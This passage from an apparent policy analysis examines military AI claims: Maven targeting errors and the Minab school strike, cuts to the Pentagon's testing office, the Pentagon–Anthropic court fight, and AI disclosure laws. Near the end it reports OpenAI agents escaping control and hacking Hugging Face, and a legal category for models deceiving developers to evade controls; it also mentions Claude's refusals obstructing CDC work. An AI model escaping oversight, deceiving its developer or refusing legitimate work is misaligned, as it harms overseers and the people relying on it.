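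None of these figures shows how many of the targets were valid. A count of targets hit is also weak evidence of military success. O'Connor writes that Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

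The Post's sources also said Maven analyses the results of strikes. This analysis may help busy staff, but it is not an independent check if Maven relies on the same records it used to propose the target. The Patriot computer's unconfirmed "probable kills" had a similar weakness.

### What investigations of particular strikes found

The US military keeps secret how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria Maven has aided since 2017, according to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an error rate, though they can learn something from the few strikes where Maven's role is public.

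One took place in October 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. A test of how well Maven recognises vehicles would therefore have counted the detection as a success even if Barakat was telling the truth.

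After strikes in Iraq, a Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not establish whether Maven contributed to his death, because a bomb can kill a bystander even when the target is correct. Shabibi also studied Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but the public does not know which strikes used Maven, so the increase is not good evidence that Maven was the cause.

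Much more is known about the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed a series of preventable failures.

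Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database (Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*). Staff looked at the building again in later years without updating the targeting database.

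When the White House demanded an overwhelming attack, planners had little time to finalise targets. Preparing a proposed target list had taken hours in earlier wars, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

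According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. The investigators do not seem to have found a malfunction either. But if staff wrongly thought Maven was checking for stale intelligence, then nobody was checking for it. Palantir later added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies. This suggests a check was technically possible, but not that it would have caught the error at Minab.

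Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, but Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. By September the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for several months, officials said, but it was still unreleased in late November. UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the claim that staff relied too heavily on AI depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to blame software or budget cuts rather than commanders.

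### What an operational test would have to measure

In an operational test, a weapon's ordinary users try it under realistic conditions. To test Maven this way, testers could give targeting staff sites whose true use the testers already know, and have the staff work at the pace of a real campaign. The sites should include difficult cases, such as a barracks that has become a school, a decoy, or a building with conflicting entries in separate databases. The testers would count how many of the targets the staff approved were valid, how many real military sites they missed, and how many of Maven's errors they caught.

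For the counterfactual test, a comparable team should do the same work without Maven. The test should measure the number of mistakes as well as the error rate. If the team with Maven approves ten times as many targets at twice the error rate, it makes 20 times as many mistakes. Commanders might accept a higher error rate in an emergency, but they need to know that they are doing so.

The test would also have to be large. If a team approved 300 targets without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 130 of 13,000 targets would be wrong.

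Even a large test would miss situations that nobody had thought of, so the military would also need to investigate real strikes, much as Israeli survey teams inspected Scud impact sites in 1991. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

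### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The office sets policy for the armed services' own test teams, oversees the tests of major weapons, and reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress. It is well placed to check a claim about Maven's accuracy because its staff can see classified results and do not work for the programme whose managers want to buy or keep the system.

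On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He wrote in a memo that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The office lost fewer people than this suggests because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 106 filled posts, while a defence official had told Defense News that 82 civilians worked there. Authorised posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

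The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff said they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff in a shrunken office have an interest in saying this, but GAO also found more concrete harm. For example, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months after Hegseth's order ended a support contract.

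As of February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts under a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The reports described how well major weapons performed in tests and what faults they had. Readers now need a military-standard access card, which officials issue only after an FBI background check. The department said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public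 view* (2026).

This claim about the danger of AI is somewhat plausible. A model can read 25 annual reports much faster than an analyst can, and intelligence services have long pieced secrets together from individually harmless fragments. But restricting the old reports protects very little, because foreign governments had years to download them and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has put copies online. The argument is stronger for future reports, which no adversary has copied yet, but Congress and the public need those reports to judge new weapons.

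Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the removal in a letter to Hegseth on 12 August, writing that it appeared to be an attempt to avoid disclosing what the public needs to know about expensive weapons (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also quoted the law that governs the testing office, which says that when a report is classified or restricted, the director must at the same time send Congress a version that needs no such protection. The quoted passage concerns only what Congress receives, but *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) says that the office also has a legal duty to publish the reports online.

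Officials have handled similar worries with milder measures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they briefly took the reports off the website but gave printed copies to news organisations. In 2021 the office planned a public report without the most sensitive details and a fuller one for Congress and defence officials, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD to Redact Delicate Info in Public Document on System Testing* (2021). This arrangement also let officials choose what to leave out, but members of Congress with the fuller version could compare the two.

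## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military need

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test of how well Anthropic's Claude performed inside Maven. But in early 2026 both sides made strong claims about the model while they argued over the terms of its use. Defense officials said the military needed Claude without restrictions, and then that Anthropic was a security risk. Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own. Two federal courts have since examined parts of this argument, with opposite results for the company.

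### From contract talks to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

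In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

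The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, but he gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban. On 3 March Hegseth issued formal designations under two procurement laws, and the department then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

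Appeals under one of the laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under Section 3252 |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under Section 4713, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | California district court | Found the orders and the Section 3252 designation unlawful |
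| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Section 4713 designation by 2 to 1 |

Because the second designation survived, the department can still exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may use the model.

### The four-page case against Anthropic

In California, the department filed the whole administrative record, meaning the documents behind Hegseth's decision, on the public docket. The department's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. The memo's author, Emil Michael, was the under secretary for research and engineering and was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

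Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn statements that the company hands over a finished model and can't alter it or shut it down afterwards. A new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The department did not rebut this. Michael repeated his warning about a shutdown in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The department eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

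The department fell back on the possibility that Anthropic would hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. This could happen in principle, because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. It said it could no longer trust Anthropic, mainly because the company had insisted on its limits and criticised the department in the press. It also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

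Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin also cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential. The threat is weaker evidence than the email, because an army that depends more on a product has more to fear from an unreliable supplier. Still, it is hard to see how forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the model would reduce that risk.

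### How the judges treated the security judgment

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

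The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. MeriTalk reported that in April its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI in wartime. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the panel accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but not that the designation was silencing it. The ruling covered only the period while the case continued.

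The September outcome depended largely on the statute's wording. Section 3252, the law in the California case, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might prevent Claude from doing necessary work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

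ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Hegseth declared the supply chain risk label "Confirmed". He was right that the court had upheld it, but the majority did so without needing to find that Anthropic was disloyal or likely to commit sabotage. As with the Patriot's "interceptions", people who hear the official term will probably assume it means more than it does. On the majority's reading, the term could apply to any developer that trains its model to refuse requests the department considers lawful.

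The two courts considered much the same evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's reasons in the D.C. Circuit also came largely from Michael's memo. Judges in both cases could read the department's reasons, unlike the Supreme Court in the B-29 case, which deferred to officials about a report it had not read. The judges disagreed about what the law required those reasons to show.

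The fear that Claude would refuse lawful work is also easy to test. The department could give the military version several thousand lawful tasks, count the refusals, and repeat the test with each new version. It already tests models before deploying them, but Lin's order cites no results of this kind. The nearest example is from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode shows that built-in refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic intended the obstruction or that the military version had the same fault.

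On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

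### Did operations require unrestricted use?

The demand for "all lawful uses" implied that the military could not do its job properly under Anthropic's two limits. The obvious evidence would be a lawful operation that one of the limits had stopped or delayed. Lin's long account of the record mentions no such operation, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

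The department's best evidence was Michael's description of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is what they proposed, the department was right to object, since a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But that is an objection to how Anthropic would grant exceptions, and it doesn't show that the military needed autonomous weapons run by Claude or how often it would have asked for an exception.

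Officials may have had plans for such weapons that they could not discuss in public. They could have asked Lin to review classified evidence in private, but her order does not mention a request.

### Was Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic published little evidence for its claim that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei made the claim in an email to Michael, basing it on Claude's training and testing. On 15 January he sent a longer explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits, which he said came from the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Lin cited these emails and the executives' sworn statements, but no error rates. She did not decide whether Anthropic was right, because her ruling depended on why the government had acted against the company.

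The public evidence is indirect. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. It also tests factual recall, which has little to do with a model's ability to tell a troop carrier from a school bus.

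The claim is still plausible. Anthropic stood by it at the risk of losing far more revenue than the contract was worth, although it also benefits from a reputation for caution. But "reliable enough" means little without an error rate. If Anthropic had published how often Claude chose the wrong target in a simulation, the department could have challenged the test or argued that a higher rate was acceptable. An operational test could then have shown which side was right about the model's error rate, but not how many wrongful deaths are acceptable.

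A reliability test would not settle the dispute over the other limit, on surveillance. Amodei's main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A perfectly reliable model would make that problem worse. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, which is a question of reliability.

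### Moving the classified work to other models

Anthropic's dispute with the department became an unplanned test of whether the military needed Claude, because the department had to do without it. At first, US forces still used Claude through Maven in the bombing of Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. This suggests that the military couldn't replace the model overnight, at least without disrupting the campaign, but it doesn't show that the model was irreplaceable.

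According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department's original 180-day deadline had passed about a week earlier, so the last tenth was apparently harder to move than planned.

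The department does not appear to have confirmed that it finished the move, or to have published the cost, which would include new contracts, staff time, security checks, retraining and any delays to work in the meantime. Outsiders can tell that most of the work was replaceable within about six months, but not how expensive it was to replace. The expense matters because a system can also be called necessary on the grounds that replacing it would be very expensive.

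The evidence about quality is anecdotal. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo against it, so he had an interest in saying this. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the government's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox. A fair comparison would give both models the same tools and tasks, then measure mistakes as well as time.

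### Needing a product and needing a capability

Moving the classified work to other large language models weakens any claim that the military needed Claude in particular, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the military needed a large language model at all. To test that, the department would have to compare its staff's work with and without such a model, much as the oversight board compared the phone-records programme with ordinary requests to phone companies.

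The military's need for a particular model can also change over time. In late February, Claude was the only leading model cleared for the most secret networks, and some staff may have had no adequate substitute, but they had one by September. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, and said he would have thought so even without the dispute, because the best model might change every month.

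Even if the department badly needed language models, it might have been able to do everything it had planned within Anthropic's two limits. Other vendors accepted the department's terms, which shows that it could buy models without those limits, but not that it needed to use them in ways Anthropic prohibited.

Anthropic can also achieve less by refusing because the department can replace Claude. If the department runs an autonomous weapon with an equally unreliable rival model, Anthropic's limit has kept Claude out of the weapon without making anyone safer. The department conceded that other models are just as opaque as Claude, so replacing Claude did not remove the risk of hidden faults. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models in step with its growing number of vendors.

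### Who decides what the military may do

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this rhetoric is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, calls this a matter of accountability. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said in a statement from the institute that a company could decline the government's business, but could not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

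The day before Hegseth made this accusation, Amodei said in his public refusal that Anthropic understood that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The company refused to supply its product for two purposes and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Its executives' evidence also indicates that it could not have stopped an operation, because it had no access to the model once the military was using it.

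The word "lawful" does not settle the dispute either, because in practice the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and their opinions may be secret and may be wrong. A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records for years before an appeals court ruled that the statute did not allow it. A company that expects a similar mistake has some reason to write its own limits into a contract, though doing so replaces the government's legal judgment with its own.

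The extent of Anthropic's veto depended on whether the department could use another supplier. While Claude was the only leading model on the most secret networks, Anthropic's refusal could have left commanders without a tool they had come to rely on. Once seven other vendors had clearance, the refusal meant only that the department had to use another company's model. Thayer's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier and to end a contract whose terms the military can't accept, but a much weaker reason to call that supplier a security risk.

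## What disclosure laws require, and what they exempt

Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came out because the company sued. Disclosure laws are supposed to bring out evidence without a lawsuit. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most powerful AI models, and the European Union's AI Act covers these models too. All four laws require developers to publish some information about their models' dangers, but they let them withhold a good deal, and they treat military work differently.

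### The dangers the laws cover

The three state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's strictest duties start at about a tenth of that amount of computing.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces California's law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

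This wording leaves out much of the danger that Anthropic claimed Mythos poses. If a criminal gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack himself, a human is overseeing the attack, so the developer apparently does not have to assess that risk.

The laws also exclude information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This counterfactual test is stricter than the one Anthropic used to defend Fable 5, because a developer can't excuse its model's answers by showing that rival models give the same ones.

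### What developers publish and what they send to officials

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must follow its own framework, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties but also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one.

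All three state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The laws don't distinguish between overstating and understating a risk, so a company could break them by exaggerating a danger to advertise its model as well as by hiding one.

Developers send other information only to officials. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents", mostly cases where a model's theft, escape or misuse has already hurt someone. State public records laws don't apply to these documents. Officials will publish anonymised annual reports on the incidents, but so few companies are involved that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

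The EU relies more on its own officials. The AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess risks, report serious incidents and give technical documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when it asks. The Commission can also test a model itself. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, which must include random samples from the tests so that it is harder to show officials only the best results. The public gets only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

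| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) | August 2025 |
| Public gets | Framework, summaries of risk assessments | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents under the code |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
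| Who routinely sees more than the public | State officials (incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments) | Same as California | Same as California, plus an auditor who sees the unredacted documents | The AI Office (frameworks and model reports under the code) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

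For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Redactions and the Illinois audit

The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, but only in as much detail as "the concerns that justify redaction" permit. A company could therefore redact its model's score on the classified test under Executive Order 14409 and give little explanation. In California and New York, a state lawyer who suspected an excessive redaction would have to demand the original in an investigation.

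Illinois goes further in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (often called SB 315), which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it published, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

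Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, which is partly true. The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the disclosure rules, including the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who found that a published summary contradicted the company's test results should report it. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests. If the company's testers made little effort to draw out what the model could do, an honest auditor might find only that they followed the framework. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and even the state receives only the redacted report.

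### One model for civilians and one for soldiers

Suppose an American company releases a model called Heron in 2028 to customers in all three states and the EU. In tests without its safeguards, Heron gave expert-level help with a nerve agent in 12 of 100 attempts.

The public would get Heron's framework and a summary of the results. The summary might give the 12% figure, or it could just describe Heron as offering "limited assistance, below our threshold", because the laws don't require rates, test conditions or margins of error. The Illinois auditor could ask to see the full results. If the company had signed the EU code, the AI Office would receive a report on the model with sample answers.

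The company then builds Heron-D, a version only for the US Defense Department. California's law still applies, because Heron-D is a frontier model and giving it to a customer to use counts as deploying it, even if that customer is an army. But "lawful activity of the federal government" can't count as a catastrophic risk, so the company need not assess what lawful military operations with Heron-D might do. The company would still have to consider whether Heron-D could escape its control.

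SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. If the Defense Department's contract prohibited the company from revealing anything about Heron-D, the company could publish nothing about it. The company would still have to publish the rest of the report if the contract prohibited only the release of test results. The department and its supplier can therefore decide through their contract how much of the state law applies, and both may prefer secrecy.

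New York and Illinois also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but their main provisions have no exception for federal contracts. New York's law applies only if the company develops, deploys or runs Heron-D at least partly in the state. In either state, the company could redact national security information and argue that federal law overrides state law. Illinois law entitles the auditor to the relevant material, but the state can't grant a federal security clearance, so an uncleared auditor would have to leave anything classified out of the audit.

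If Germany's defence ministry bought the model instead, Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act would matter. It excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor therefore gets the same exclusion as an army. Because the purpose must be "exclusively" military, defence or national security, Heron-D would lose the exclusion if the company also sold it to hospitals. The ordinary Heron stays under the Act whatever happens to Heron-D. The exclusion may not cover a model supplied on its own, because it refers to "AI systems", whereas the duties described above fall on "general-purpose AI models", which the Act treats separately. A company that supplied only a model to the ministry would probably claim the exclusion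 anyway.

California's exceptions would help the company less with a German customer than with an American one. They cover only the activities and contracts of the US federal government, and the provision allowing redactions for national security mentions only US national security. On paper, the company could have to give Californians a report on a model for the German military that it could withhold if the customer were the Pentagon. It would probably cite trade secrets or public safety to redact the report.

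### Staff who report a false safety claim

Suppose a member of Heron's risk team knows that the company ran the nerve agent test five times and published only the most reassuring result. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, so SB 53 should protect this employee for reporting the unpublished tests.

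The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If the company punishes her and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then must prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

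These protections don't cover telling a journalist. An engineer outside the risk team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections but doesn't place the same burden of proof on the company. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York depend on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and can protect people who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

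None of these laws lets an employee hand over classified results. If the nerve agent tests concerned Heron-D and their results were classified, California's attorney general would usually lack the clearance to read them, and the employee could face prosecution for sending them. She would need a recipient with both a clearance and the authority to investigate.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity can qualify as an urgent concern, so in principle an employee could report that an agency had exaggerated to Congress what a secret model could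 do. Military work outside intelligence has separate channels, including the Defense Department's inspector general. Roy Woodruff's letters at Livermore show why a reporting channel should bypass the employee's own managers.

### The laws in practice

In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one for the danger of losing control of a model, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. The group could make this complaint because the law requires a public framework, which outsiders can compare with OpenAI's conduct. But outsiders can't tell from a missing assessment how dangerous the model is.

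Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The attack fell outside the law because the definition of an incident generally requires death, injury or enormous damage. One category does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception also demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

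California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

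Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, the company provided little more than public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop's reporting). OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has tested either account. If Bonta's is right, even a state official with a subpoena could not get the evidence he needed to check OpenAI's assurances.

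UK AISI's tests of Mythos and Garrity's review of Anthropic's ledger are the best outside checks on a danger claim so far. Both used material that SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish.

### Objections from developers and advocates

Industry often complains that companies face different rules in every state. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the result an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The complaint is weaker for publication than for other duties, because the three states require nearly the same documents. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The Illinois audit, however, does add to companies' costs. All three laws let federal incident-reporting rules replace their own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, and Illinois also expects the federal rules to require audits. President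 Trump has instead tried to block state AI safety laws by executive order, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

In Europe, Meta refused to sign the code of practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, by contrast, asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, according to Chen (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

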